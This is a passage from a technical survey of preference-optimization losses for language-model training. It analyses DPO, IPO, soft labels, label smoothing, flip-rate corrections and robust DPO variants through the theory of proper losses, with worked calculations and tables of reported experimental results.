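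Under IPO, the best gap for a pair with one label is 1/(2τ). Training multiplies the winner's odds against the loser by 148 with τ = 0.1 and by 1.65 with τ = 1, so the trainer can still control how far the policy moves. But the preference probability implied by the gap, ½ + τh, is 1 in both cases, so IPO has not recovered the 80%. IPO fits the same observed frequency as DPO, but its link maps a probability of 1 to a finite gap. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes IPO as setting the same target for every pair in the dataset, which strengthens the training signal where the true gap is small and weakens it where the true gap is large.

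SimPO's margin does not solve the problem. When the winner leads by exactly the margin, the factor that scales the gradient is still one half, the same as DPO's at a gap of zero, and it remains positive at every larger gap. Training therefore keeps widening the gap beyond the margin, although *The Alignment Paradox* describes the push as ending there.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrated the objection with a policy over only three responses, a uniform reference policy and one label per pair: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. They trained for 18,000 steps and repeated each run ten times. DPO's policy converged to always writing A, for every penalty strength they tried. IPO's policy stayed closer to the reference policy as τ increased. By the formula, its optimal probabilities for τ = 1 are 0.45 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.23 for C. If C had beaten A instead, the three labels would have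 formed a cycle, and DPO's optimum would have been the reference policy. A single label per pair therefore leads to infinite gaps only when no other comparison contradicts it.

They regard the opposite case as more common in real data. When there are many possible responses and few labels, some responses appear once and lose, and DPO drives their probability to zero on the strength of that one comparison. (The dataset they print for this test never compares C with anything, in which case DPO's loss would not constrain C at all, so the printed version is probably incomplete.)

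### How far training gets towards an infinite gap

Replacing DPO with a separate reward network doesn't remove the infinite optimum, since the network's log loss is also lowest when the rewards of a single-label pair are infinitely far apart. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think RLHF is less affected because developers regularise the reward network, which then underfits the labels. If that is right, the two-stage method benefits from not fully minimising its reward loss, and DPO might benefit from this too.

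A network that treats similar pairs alike can learn a probability even when each pair has only one label. If the simpler answer wins in seventy of a hundred such pairs, the loss is lowest when the gap is 0.85 for all of them. The gaps grow without limit only if the model can separate the data, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives every recorded winner a positive gap. A model with billions of parameters may well be able to separate the data.

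Evidence about real training is indirect. If DPO made the gaps infinite, it would correct every pair that the reference policy ranks wrongly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* found that DPO rarely corrects such pairs, so training evidently stops well before that point, though not necessarily at the right probabilities. The same paper shows that a policy with zero IPO loss still favours the loser if the reference policy favours it by more than a factor of e^(1/(2τ)), which is 148 for τ = 0.1.

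Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a partial remedy. The gap grows slowly because the gradient shrinks as the gap increases. If each step moves the gap by 0.1 times the gradient, a pair with one label reaches a gap of 0.85 after about 22 steps, 2.2 after 100, 4.6 after 1,000 and 6.9 after 10,000. Tang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the stopping point matters. Their policies first improved and then got worse as training moved them further from the reference policy, and policies trained with different values of β could reach the same distance after different numbers of steps.

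Early stopping limits the gaps but does not make them informative. In the calculation above, training should stop after 22 steps for a pair with a true preference probability of 0.7 and after about 100 steps for a pair at 0.9. If each pair has one label and the model treats them separately, their gaps are identical at every step, so no single stopping point is right for both.

Collecting more labels per pair addresses the cause of the problem, but it can take many labels. At a true probability of 0.8, five annotators all choose the same response about a third of the time, and ten do so about 11% of the time. At 0.99, ten annotators are unanimous about 90% of the time, so the observed frequency is usually still 1. A soft label gives the loss a target probability, such as 0.8, instead of a winner. The best gap for every pair is then finite and equals the log-odds of the target, so training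 recovers the target probability even if it is wrong.

### Comparisons in training

Tang and colleagues compared six losses (logistic, hinge, squared, exponential, truncated quadratic and Savage) on text summarisation. In the first experiment, they used a preference model with 11 billion parameters instead of human annotators, both to relabel the dataset and to evaluate the trained policies, which had 110 million parameters. For each loss, they trained for 20,000 steps at several values of β and evaluated a checkpoint every 2,000 steps.

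All six losses reached similar peak win rates at a similar distance from the reference policy. Exponential loss was slightly ahead, but Tang and colleagues caution that the difference may not be statistically significant. The best β was about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and about 10 for most of the others, although the best value for logistic loss was nearer 1 in their separate breakdown.

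The links explain part of this difference. Tang and colleagues write IPO as (βρ − 1)², where ρ is the same log-ratio gap as h, so their β equals 2τ. At η = 0.7, the best value of βρ is 0.4 under squared loss and 0.85 under logistic loss. DPO therefore needs a β about twice as large to move the policy by the same amount, and at η = 0.99 it needs one nearly five times as large. Retuning β can match the two losses at one preference probability but not at all of them.

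Exponential loss doesn't fit that explanation. When preferences are moderate, its best gaps are close to those of squared loss (0.42 and 0.4 for η = 0.7). Yet at large values of β, policies trained with exponential loss drifted about as far from the reference policy as those trained with logistic and Savage losses. Policies trained with squared loss stayed closer, and those trained with the hinge were in between. Tang and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the losses behave at large gaps. Squared loss narrows the gap once it passes the target, the hinge stops changing it, and the other three keep widening it with a shrinking gradient. The losses behave this way on a single recorded win, so the single-label problem seems to have affected real training, although it did not lower the best win rate once β was tuned.

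The second experiment used the original human labels, and Google's PaLM-2 model judged 2,000 summaries. All the losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and their peak performance was similar. The differences in optimal β from the first experiment did not reappear. Performance depended more on β than on the choice of loss.

Newer comparisons use larger models and more general tasks. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-Instruct model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. AI systems supplied the labels, with GPT-4 judging most of the training data for Mistral and a reward model judging the Llama pairs. The table gives win rates in percent, with the AlpacaEval 2 figures adjusted for length.

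| Method | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 48.2 | 33.1 | 20.6 | 16.4 |
| SimPO | 53.7 | 33.8 | 21.5 | 17.0 |
| FocalPO | 54.7 | 34.6 | 22.5 | 17.1 |

FocalPO has the highest score in each column, but most of its leads over SimPO are a point or less. Without the length adjustment, SimPO is ahead on AlpacaEval 2 for Mistral, by 21.4 to 20.1. Compared with DPO, SimPO drops the reference policy, averages over length and adds a margin, so its five-point gain on Llama can't be credited to the margin alone.

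Liu and colleagues also tried the ordinary focal weighting, a factor of 1 − p that emphasises pairs the model ranks wrongly, and it did worse than DPO. The focal loss is strictly proper composite with the right link and FocalPO's loss is improper, yet the focal loss produced the worse policy in this comparison. Win rates depend on which responses a judge likes, and a trainer could raise them with a loss that exaggerates every preference. Neither study tested whether the trained gaps, converted with the correct link, matched how often people chose each response.

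## Soft labels, label smoothing and weighting

A strictly proper loss recovers the probability with which labels occur in the training data. If a trainer averages, smooths or reweights the labels, the loss may recover a different probability. Even with unaltered labels, a trainer who misunderstands what they measure can misinterpret the recovered probability.

### What a preference label measures

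Suppose a dataset gives the short explanation of the blue sky a soft label of 0.7. The label could be the share of annotators who chose that explanation. *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) interprets preference probabilities this way, as variation among experts whose tastes differ slightly. The label could also be how often one annotator chose the explanation when asked repeatedly, or the probability given by a judge model, a language model that compares responses in place of a person. These numbers can differ widely. If seventy annotators always choose the short explanation and thirty never do, the share is 0.7, but each annotator's frequency is 0 or 1.

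*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to get a soft label from a judge model. A developer can repeat the question and average the verdicts, ask the judge for a number, or compare the probabilities it gives to the two tokens that could name the winner. Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, compared token probabilities from Google's PaLM 2-L. They averaged over both orders of the responses because judges tend to favour one position. On popular datasets, the labels clustered between 0.95 and 1. A label of 0.95 here describes the judge's certainty, which need not match the share of people who would agree.

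### Cross-entropy on soft labels

*Cross-entropy* is log loss averaged over a soft label q:

−q ln σ(d) − (1 − q) ln σ(−d),

where d is the reward gap. This is the formula for expected log loss with q in place of η, so the minimum is at σ(d) = q. A label of 0.7 from a hundred annotators gives the same average loss as a hundred separate records with seventy wins.

The formula is linear in q, so if a network gives similar pairs the same prediction, their average loss depends only on their average label, and training recovers that average. Random label errors therefore cancel out with enough data, but a consistently overconfident judge will produce an overconfident model. The same is true of any strictly proper loss if the trainer weights its two penalties by q and 1 − q.

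Asadi and colleagues describe DPO and several of its variants as classifiers that differ only in their targets and losses. DPO uses cross-entropy with a target of 1 for the recorded winner. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, lowers the target to 1 − ε. RPO converts ratings of the two responses into a soft label and uses cross-entropy. Distilled DPO uses the same soft labels but penalises the squared difference between the predicted and target log-odds.

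Distilled DPO's squared-difference loss is not linear in the label. Suppose a network gives two pairs the same prediction, and their labels are 0.5 and 0.99. Cross-entropy is lowest when that prediction is the mean label, 0.745. Distilled DPO's loss is lowest at the mean of the labels' log-odds, which corresponds to a probability of 0.91, so one very confident label can outweigh a label of 0.5.

Asadi and colleagues also argue that IPO avoids infinite gaps because it has soft targets, not because it squares the error. With ε = 0.1, cDPO's best gap for a pair with one label is 2.20, whatever the true preference probability.

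### Smoothing and random flips

*Label smoothing* replaces every recorded win with a target slightly below 1, as cDPO does. If the first response wins with probability η, its average target is

(1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η) = ε + (1 − 2ε)η.

With a true probability of η = 0.9 and a smoothing rate of ε = 0.1, minimizing a strictly proper loss leads to a prediction of 0.82 instead of 0.9. Reid and Williamson prove that, for any composite loss, smoothing at rate ε gives the same expected loss as flipping each label with probability ε, so random labeling mistakes at that rate have the same effect.

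Smoothing therefore doesn't repair flipped labels. If annotators have already flipped 10% of the labels, smoothing at the same rate moves the probabilities towards 0.5 a second time.

| True probability | After 10% flips | After 10% flips and smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The order of the probabilities stays the same, and anyone who knows both rates can recover the first column. Smoothing can still be useful for limiting the gap when each pair has a single label, but the trainer's choice of ε sets the limit.

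### Undoing a known flip rate

If the trainer knows the flip rate, a different combination of penalties cancels the flips. Write ℓ₁ for the loss when the first response truly wins and ℓ₀ for the loss when it truly loses. We want corrected losses, c₁ for a recorded win and c₀ for a recorded loss, that equal the original losses on average over the flips:

(1 − ε)c₁ + εc₀ = ℓ₁ and εc₁ + (1 − ε)c₀ = ℓ₀.

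Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε, the second by ε, and subtracting gives

c₁ = ((1 − ε)ℓ₁ − εℓ₀) / (1 − 2ε).

The formula for c₀ is the same with ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ exchanged. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applies this correction to DPO's loss and calls the method rDPO. The correction in effect replaces the labels 1 and 0 with numbers outside that range. With ε = 0.1, a recorded win counts as 1.125 and a recorded loss as −0.125. If the first response wins 82% of the recorded choices, the average label is 0.82 × 1.125 − 0.18 × 0.125 = 0.9, which is the true probability.

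Correcting the labels moves them further apart, so their average is less precise. Each corrected label has variance s(1 − s)/(1 − 2ε)², where s is the frequency of recorded wins. Under log loss, the gradient with respect to the score is the prediction minus the label, so it has the same variance. The following figures are for a true probability of 0.9.

| Flip rate | Recorded wins | Corrected labels | Variance compared with clean labels |
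| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.125 and −0.125 | 2.6 times |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.33 and −0.33 | 5.9 times |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 1.75 and −0.75 | 16 times |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 3 and −2 | 68 times |

The last column is also the number of labels needed to match the precision of one clean label. At a flip rate of one half, the labels contain no information, and the formula divides by zero.

The correction also worsens the problem of infinite gaps. When a pair has only one label, the gradient of DPO's loss with respect to the gap shrinks toward zero as the gap grows. With ε = 0.1, the magnitude of rDPO's gradient never falls below 0.125, so its loss decreases without limit.

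A trainer can avoid that by applying the flips to the prediction instead of the labels. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact likelihood of a recorded win under a known flip rate, and its negative logarithm is

−ln((1 − ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d)).

This is log loss for the recorded label. At a flip rate ε of 0.1, a predicted preference probability of 0.9 becomes a predicted label frequency of 0.82. That is the correct frequency if the true preference probability is 0.9, so the expected loss is lowest at the true probability. The loss on one label can't exceed −ln ε, which is 2.30 here, and its gradient shrinks toward zero at large gaps. Luo and colleagues explain that cDPO's loss is an upper bound on this one.

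All of these corrections need a flip rate from outside the data, because a recorded frequency of 0.82 could mean a true probability of 0.9 with 10% flips, or 0.82 with none. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that rates from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise. The thirty annotators who preferred the long explanation of the blue sky made no mistake, so a trainer who counts them as flips and sets ε to 0.3 will wrongly correct a true probability of 0.7 to 1. Asking the same annotators again would help to separate mistakes from disagreement.

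### Weighting one outcome

Giving one outcome more weight also changes the optimal prediction. In the earlier example, doubling one log-loss penalty moved it from 0.7 to 0.82. For preference pairs, the same change doubles the odds and so adds ln 2, about 0.69, to every optimal gap.

Giving a pair the same weight whichever response wins has no such effect, because it multiplies the pair's expected loss by a constant. *Soft Preference Optimization* proves that, for its log loss, such symmetric weights leave the final policy unchanged if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the data cover every pair and the policy can be any distribution. Otherwise, the weights influence which pairs the policy fits best.

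Gans argues for learning unweighted probabilities first and accounting for how bad each mistake is afterwards. If missing an event is twice as bad as a false alarm, the right rule is to act whenever the event's probability η is above 1/3. A perfectly trained model with double weight on events and a cutoff of one half gives the same decisions, because its output passes one half exactly when η passes 1/3.

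The two approaches differ when something in training, such as regularisation, discourages a network from distinguishing similar cases. If the weighted loss rewards extra information less, the network may merge cases it would otherwise distinguish. Suppose it outputs 0.6 for two equally common kinds of event with true probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8. In the earlier umbrella problem, people with a threshold of 0.5 would then act in both cases and lose 0.05 on average. People with a threshold of 0.3 would lose nothing, and nobody would gain from the merging. Gans proves that under certain conditions, unweighted training is at least as good as weighted training for every such decision problem. Unweighted training also lets users weigh errors differently while using the same model.

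For log loss, one of these conditions holds only if neither weight is above 1. Weights of 1 and ½ meet it but weights of 2 and 1 do not, although both pairs double the odds. With weights of 2 and 1, the loss rewards information more than plain log loss does, so weighting could even make the model more informative. The argument therefore depends partly on the overall scale of the loss, which a trainer could offset by changing the strength of regularisation. Gans makes an exception for people who find it hard to turn a probability into a decision, for whom a model with the costs built in may work better.

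### Geometric averaging

Furuta and colleagues use soft labels differently. They replace the winner's probability with a geometric average of the two responses' probabilities, π(y₁)^q π(y₂)^(1−q), and the loser's with π(y₁)^(1−q) π(y₂)^q. They do the same for the reference policy. The ratio of the two averages is (π(y₁)/π(y₂))^(2q−1), so the loss becomes

−ln σ((2q − 1)d).

The label multiplies the reward gap. A pair with q = 0.5 has no influence on training, and one with q = 0.95 has nearly as much as under DPO. But the loss keeps falling as the gap grows in favor of the preferred response, so for any label other than 0.5 the best gap is infinite. Even an accurate label of 0.7 therefore does not produce a prediction of 0.7. With labels of 0 and 1, however, the loss is the same as DPO's, and the model can learn the right probability from the proportions of the two labels.

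Early stopping does not restore it. If every pair's gap starts at zero and each training step moves it by 0.1 times the gradient, the gaps change as follows.

| Label | Gap that matches the label | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 2.2 | 4.6 |

After 1,000 steps, the gap is larger for a label of 0.7 than for 0.9. Weak labels slow the gap's growth at first, but the gradient takes longer to fade.

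The method nevertheless produced better text. Furuta and colleagues trained a small model, PaLM 2-XS, on pairs they had chosen to include more moderate labels. They then used PaLM 2-L to compare the trained model's responses with GPT-4's. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won. Plasma Plan is a set of everyday planning tasks.

| Dataset | DPO | cDPO with soft labels | Geometric averaging |
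| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit summaries | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 16.2 | 16.1 | 19.8 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 41.0 | 39.5 | 43.3 |
| Plasma Plan | 66.2 | 35.7 | 72.4 |

Here cDPO is cross-entropy on the soft labels, which is the strictly proper choice. It did worst on every dataset, but on average it was the best at predicting which of two plans the judge would prefer. DPO's accuracy fell from 94% to 62% on plans by GPT-4 and 66% on plans by GPT-3.5, both unlike the training data.

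Furuta and colleagues attribute the contrast to greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step instead of sampling, so only the peak of the policy matters. In an artificial example with a hundred possible actions, cDPO matched the preferences accurately, but its policy still peaked at a low-reward action that was common in the data. Larger gaps moved the peak to better actions. Lowering β would also sharpen the policy, without distorting the probabilities, so the result is weaker evidence against accurate probabilities than against the policy they imply at a particular β. The same model supplied the labels and judged the outputs, with no human evaluation.

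### What robustness to flips means

Reid and Williamson asked whether a loss is robust to label flips that the trainer doesn't correct for. They call a loss *α-robust* at η if some prediction minimises the expected loss both at η and at the probability that results from flipping labels at rate α. Zero-one loss is α-robust at every η when α is below one half, because such flips never move a probability across one half.

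When the true probability η is 0.9, a strictly proper loss has only one minimiser, which is 0.9 with clean labels and 0.82 with 10% of labels flipped, so the loss is not robust. Reid and Williamson prove that every convex proper loss is strictly proper and conclude that no such loss is robust at any η. They overlook η = ½, which flips leave unchanged. Squared loss with a sigmoid isn't convex in the score but also leads to 0.82, so giving up convexity is not enough to make a loss robust.

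The result concerns the size of the predicted probabilities, and a sufficiently flexible model still gives the more popular response the higher one. Reid and Williamson contrast this with a theorem by Long and Servedio about a classification task. A combination of simple classifiers can solve the task perfectly, but boosting with a convex loss ends up with 50% accuracy after any amount of label noise.

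rDPO recovers the clean probability because the trainer supplies the flip rate. If the rate is wrong, so is the answer. With ε = 0.1 and clean labels, rDPO turns 0.9 into 1. In simulations by Luo and colleagues with no flipped labels, rDPO's relative error in estimating the preferences was 0.445, compared with 0.162 for DPO.

### Robust variants of DPO

Some recent methods try to avoid assuming a single flip rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the rate vary between examples and fits the recorded labels by maximum likelihood. If its model of the flips is correct, the loss remains proper for the clean preferences.

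DPO-PRO, by Kim and colleagues, instead assumes that a soft label q may be wrong by up to √(ρq(1 − q)), where the trainer chooses ρ. It trains on whichever value in that range gives the current policy the highest loss. With ρ = 0.1, a label of 0.9 leads to a prediction of 0.81, and a label of 0.7 leads to 0.56. For labels between about 0.35 and 0.65, the gap that minimizes the loss is exactly zero, so no link can recover the original label.

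Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on the UltraFeedback dataset with a small model, Phi-3-mini. With clean labels, DPO won 43.8% of comparisons and DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 won 40.3%. With 30% of the labels flipped, DPO still led by 36.2% to 33.5%. DPO-PRO led only when 60% were flipped, by 28.0% to 27.0%. At that rate most labels are wrong, and every soft label lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The best gap under DPO-PRO is then zero for every pair, so its advantage probably comes from learning very little.

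Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO gives each comparison a reliability weight between 0 and 1 and estimates the weights together with the policy. A label keeps a weight of 1 if the policy agrees with it or contradicts it only mildly. If the policy strongly contradicts the label, the weight falls, and a weight of 0 reverses the label. PLC-DPO, an earlier 2026 method, mixes each pair's loss with the loss for the reversed label, in proportions that depend on the gap. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons and used a reward model to judge the results. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. The table shows win rates in percent against DPO trained on clean labels.

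| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50.0 | not tested | not tested | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| 10% | 45.9 | 43.9 | 49.4 | 53.7 | 53.4 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 36.6 | 46.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 29.9 | 40.0 | 54.0 | 55.1 |

The results for cDPO and rDPO fit the theory. cDPO's smoothing moves the probabilities further towards one half, and rDPO's correction recovers only part of the loss, perhaps because its variance grows. *Provably Robust DPO* also reports higher win rates for rDPO than for DPO and cDPO. But *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and found that performance declined more slowly with both cDPO and rDPO than with DPO. Smoothing may therefore help in some settings by limiting the gaps.

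PLC-DPO and RW-DPO gain the most, but it is unclear whether they do so by finding the flipped labels. Both beat DPO even when no labels had been flipped. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than random corrections would have, and at most half of the labels that RW-DPO marked as suspect were flipped.

RW-DPO is also not proper when people genuinely disagree. If the preference probability is 0.9 and the method lowers the weight of the minority's labels from 1 to 0.95, the best prediction rises to 0.95. At a weight of 0.9, no finite gap minimizes the expected loss.

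A single label cannot show whether an annotator made a mistake or held a minority view. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the true reward gap d, and thought a flip as likely as not, would sometimes misjudge whether a label was flipped. The probability of this error is 1/(1 + e^|d|), or 10% when the preference probability is 0.9. Finding every flip among n comparisons requires gaps of order ln n. For their dataset, ln n is 9.9, and a gap of that size corresponds to a preference probability of 0.99995.

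## Building new preference objectives from proper losses

The pairwise losses in the earlier sections came first, and properness was a test applied afterwards. A designer can also start from proper losses and derive the objective from them. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Foundations for Preference Optimization*, do this for every step of DPO. (They later retitled the paper *DPO Unchained*, the name it has in earlier sections.)

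### The three choices in DPO

DPO combines a penalty for leaving the reference policy (the Kullback-Leibler divergence), a choice curve that turns a reward difference into a preference probability (the sigmoid), and a training loss (log loss). Zhou and colleagues work out what could replace each.

For the penalty, they consider a developer who trains a policy and later trains it again, with the finished policy as the new reference. The penalty should then be lowest when the policy stays where it is. The regret of a proper loss over all possible responses has this property, and their first theorem states that any such regret is a Bregman divergence. Write ℓ_y(π) for the loss of a forecaster who predicted the distribution π when the response turns out to be y. If every response has positive probability, maximising the expected reward minus the penalty gives

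r(y) = ℓ_y(π_ref) − ℓ_y(π) + constant,

where the constant is the same for every response to the prompt. The implicit reward therefore measures how much better the trained policy predicts y than the reference policy does. The constant cancels from the reward gap, just as β ln Z does in DPO. With log loss, the formula gives ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), DPO's log ratio before multiplication by β.

The second theorem replaces the Bradley-Terry model with conditions on people's choices. The most important, monotonicity, requires that if people prefer A to B at least as strongly as X to Y, and B to C at least as strongly as Y to Z, then they prefer A to C at least as strongly as X to Z. The other conditions concern abstention and "lotteries", in which chance decides which of two responses the annotator sees. When all the conditions hold, each response has a score, and the probability of choosing the first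 response is F(d), where d is its score minus the other response's and F is strictly increasing. F(d) and F(−d) may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the annotator abstains.

These conditions allow more than Bradley-Terry but still exclude some preferences. Without abstention, no choice of F fits the earlier example, in which annotators choose A over B and B over C with probability 0.7 each, but A over C with probability 0.6. The score difference between A and C is the sum of two positive differences, so the probability of choosing A over C would have to be above 0.7.

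The third theorem concerns training. For any strictly decreasing function of the reward gap and any strictly increasing choice curve, there is a strictly proper binary loss whose penalty for a recorded win equals that function. The function need not be convex, but it must keep decreasing. This excludes FocalPO's loss, which falls again for extreme mistakes, and IPO's squared loss, which rises once the gap passes its target. IPO still recovers the preference probability, so a loss that fails the condition is not necessarily improper.

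DPO takes both its penalty and its training loss from log loss, and its choice curve is the inverse of log loss's canonical link. Zhou and colleagues find that several well-known variants differ from DPO in only one respect.

| Method | Loss behind the penalty | Training loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | Log | Log |
| IPO | Log | Squared |
| RRHF | Log | Boosting |
| ORPO | Log, including responses that did not occur | Log |
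| AlphaPO | A power of the probability | Log |

RRHF is an early method that trains a model to rank responses. Its loss is a hinge of width zero, which penalises a pair only if the model has the order wrong. This hinge is a limiting case of the boosting loss with the canonical link.

### Penalties for more than two responses

The binary losses in earlier sections covered only two outcomes, but the penalty concerns a distribution over every text the model could write. Log loss is practical here because it needs only the probability of the response that occurred. Squared loss seems to share this advantage, since (1 − p)² is strictly proper for a forecast of rain when p is the probability given to the actual outcome.

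With three outcomes, it fails. Suppose that A, B and C have true probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a forecaster predicts q₁, q₂ and q₃. The expected loss is

0.5(1 − q₁)² + 0.3(1 − q₂)² + 0.2(1 − q₃)².

At the minimum, 0.5(1 − q₁), 0.3(1 − q₂) and 0.2(1 − q₃) must be equal, because otherwise the forecaster could gain by moving a little probability from one outcome to another. Since the predictions add up to 1, the common value is 0.194.

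| Prediction | A | B | C | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.400 |
| Minimiser | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.387 |

The forecaster does best by nearly ruling out an outcome that happens one time in five.

The same reasoning shows which losses are proper. Suppose the loss is ℓ(p), where p is the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. For the loss to be proper, pℓ′(p) must have the same value at each of the true probabilities. With two outcomes, these are p and 1 − p, and many functions satisfy the condition. For example, (1 − p)² gives −2p(1 − p) at both. With three or more outcomes, the probabilities can vary more freely, so pℓ′(p) has to be constant. The only decreasing functions with this property are positive multiples of −ln p, plus a constant. Log loss is therefore the only proper loss for more than two outcomes that depends only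 on the probability of the outcome that occurred.

Zhou and colleagues trace this result to an unpublished one that McCarthy mentioned in 1956, and they prove it without assuming that the penalties are differentiable or the same for every outcome. Their proof holds for losses that are proper for every possible true distribution. They also claim that no other loss of this kind would work for any "lucky" target, which is too strong, since (1 − p)² has the right minimiser when three outcomes are equally likely.

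They repair this by treating each response as a separate yes-or-no event. The loss adds the penalty ℓ₁(p) for the response that occurred to the penalty ℓ₀(p) for each one that did not. If the binary loss is strictly proper, each event's expected penalty is lowest at its true probability, so the expected sum is lowest when all the probabilities are true. With squared loss, this sum is the score Brier proposed in 1950. In the example, its expected value is 0.620 at the true probabilities and 0.664 at the probabilities 0.61, 0.35 and 0.03.

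Nobody can add up penalties over every possible text, but the reward gap doesn't require it. The sums for two responses differ only in the terms for those two, so everything else cancels. What remains for each response is

ψ(π(y)) − ψ(π_ref(y)), where ψ(p) = ℓ₀(p) − ℓ₁(p).

This ψ is the canonical link of the binary loss. With squared loss, the implicit reward is 2(π(y) − π_ref(y)). This is proper but nearly useless for whole responses. A hundred-token response may have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, so even doubling that probability hardly changes the reward.

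With log loss, ψ is the log-odds, which ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) uses. ORPO also drops the reference policy. For two responses with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the log probabilities differ by 1.39 and the log-odds by 2.77. For probabilities as small as those of whole texts, the two differences are almost identical. Using log-odds instead of log probabilities therefore matters only if the probabilities are first averaged over tokens or the responses are very short.

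AlphaPO replaces ln p with (1 − p^(−α))/α, which approaches ln p as α approaches zero. With the sign reversed, this is a loss that depends only on the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred, so by the theorem it is improper for more than two outcomes. For example, if α = 1 and the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the prediction that minimizes expected loss is 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. Zhou and colleagues therefore warn that AlphaPO can break properness.

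The warning applies to the formula as a loss, but AlphaPO uses it only to compute differences in reward, and the repair can produce the same differences. The repair's implicit reward can be any smooth, strictly increasing function of p, because a designer can choose the binary loss whose weight function is the reward's slope. For AlphaPO the weight is p^(−α−1), and the repaired loss is strictly proper. AlphaPO's reward formula is therefore compatible with a proper penalty, though not with the one it most resembles. Zhou and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their repair.

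### Half of a proper loss

The third theorem seems to let a designer combine any decreasing loss with any choice curve. Zhou and colleagues conclude that designers can forget about the model of human choice. The theorem, however, starts with only one half of a proper loss, the penalty for a recorded win. The other half is the penalty for a recorded loss, and Reid and Williamson note that properness determines it from the first. By the weight-function test, the two must satisfy

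ℓ₀′(p) = −ℓ₁′(p) · p/(1 − p).

Preference training doesn't use this second half. When the second response wins, the software swaps the responses and applies the same function. So if the penalty is φ(d) when the first response wins, it is φ(−d) when the first response loses, even if the theorem gives a different penalty.

Exponential loss with the Bradley-Terry model shows the difference. The penalty for a win is e^(−d), which equals (1 − p)/p when p = σ(d). The formula then gives ℓ₀′(p) = 1/(p(1 − p)), so the matching penalty for a loss is ln(p/(1 − p)), or simply d. With these two penalties the expected loss is

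ηe^(−d) + (1 − η)d,

and its minimum is at the log-odds of η, which is 0.85 for a preference probability of 0.7. This agrees with the theorem. But training replaces the second penalty with e^d, which moves the minimum to the 0.42 found earlier.

The two calculations agree when the loss is symmetric, meaning that ℓ₀(p) = ℓ₁(1 − p), and nobody abstains. Swapping the responses then turns p into 1 − p, so

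φ(−d) = ℓ₁(1 − p) = ℓ₀(p).

Log loss is symmetric, which is why DPO has no such problem. For other objectives, the designer cannot choose everything. Once φ is fixed for all gaps, the earlier link formula gives the only choice curve without abstention that could fit it. If the choice curve is fixed instead, the designer can choose φ for positive gaps, and the slope for negative gaps must be

φ′(−d) = φ′(d) · F(d)/(1 − F(d)).

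Reid and Williamson prove the corresponding result for probabilities, that specifying one penalty on half the range from 0 to 1 completely determines a symmetric proper loss. One of their examples becomes a usable preference loss under the Bradley-Terry model. Its penalty is 1 + e^(−d) when the recorded winner's gap d is positive and 2 − d when it is negative. The loss is convex, and applying the ordinary sigmoid to d recovers the preference probability. Its slope matches that of exponential loss for positive gaps but stays at −1 for negative gaps, so one mislabelled pair can't dominate training.

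A designer who wants to keep both φ and the choice curve can make the penalty for a win φ(d) plus the matching penalty ℓ₀, evaluated for the response that lost. In the exponential case this gives e^(−d) − d, whose best gap at η = 0.7 is again 0.85. This works because the sum scores each record as two predictions, one about each response, with the same proper loss.

### A loss that is not convex

Zhou and colleagues test their freedom to abandon convexity with a modified exponential loss. It equals e^(−d) for gaps above ln(2/a), where a is a constant of at least 2. Below that point it bends over and flattens:

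φ(d) = a − (a²/4)e^d.

The penalty never exceeds *a*, and badly misranked pairs have little influence. Under the theorem, this function is half of a strictly proper loss for any choice curve.

When the data contain both label orders, however, the objective often has no finite optimum. Suppose that the first response's gap is above ln(a/2). The second response's gap is then below ln(2/a), so its penalty comes from the flattened part. The expected loss is

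(1 − η)a + e^(−d)(η − (1 − η)a²/4).

If the factor in the second pair of brackets is positive, which happens whenever η exceeds a²/(a² + 4), the expected loss keeps falling as d grows. When η is between one half and that threshold, the best gap is half the log-odds, as for ordinary exponential loss. The threshold is calculated here from the formula for the loss and does not appear in the paper. The table compares it with the paper's experimental results.

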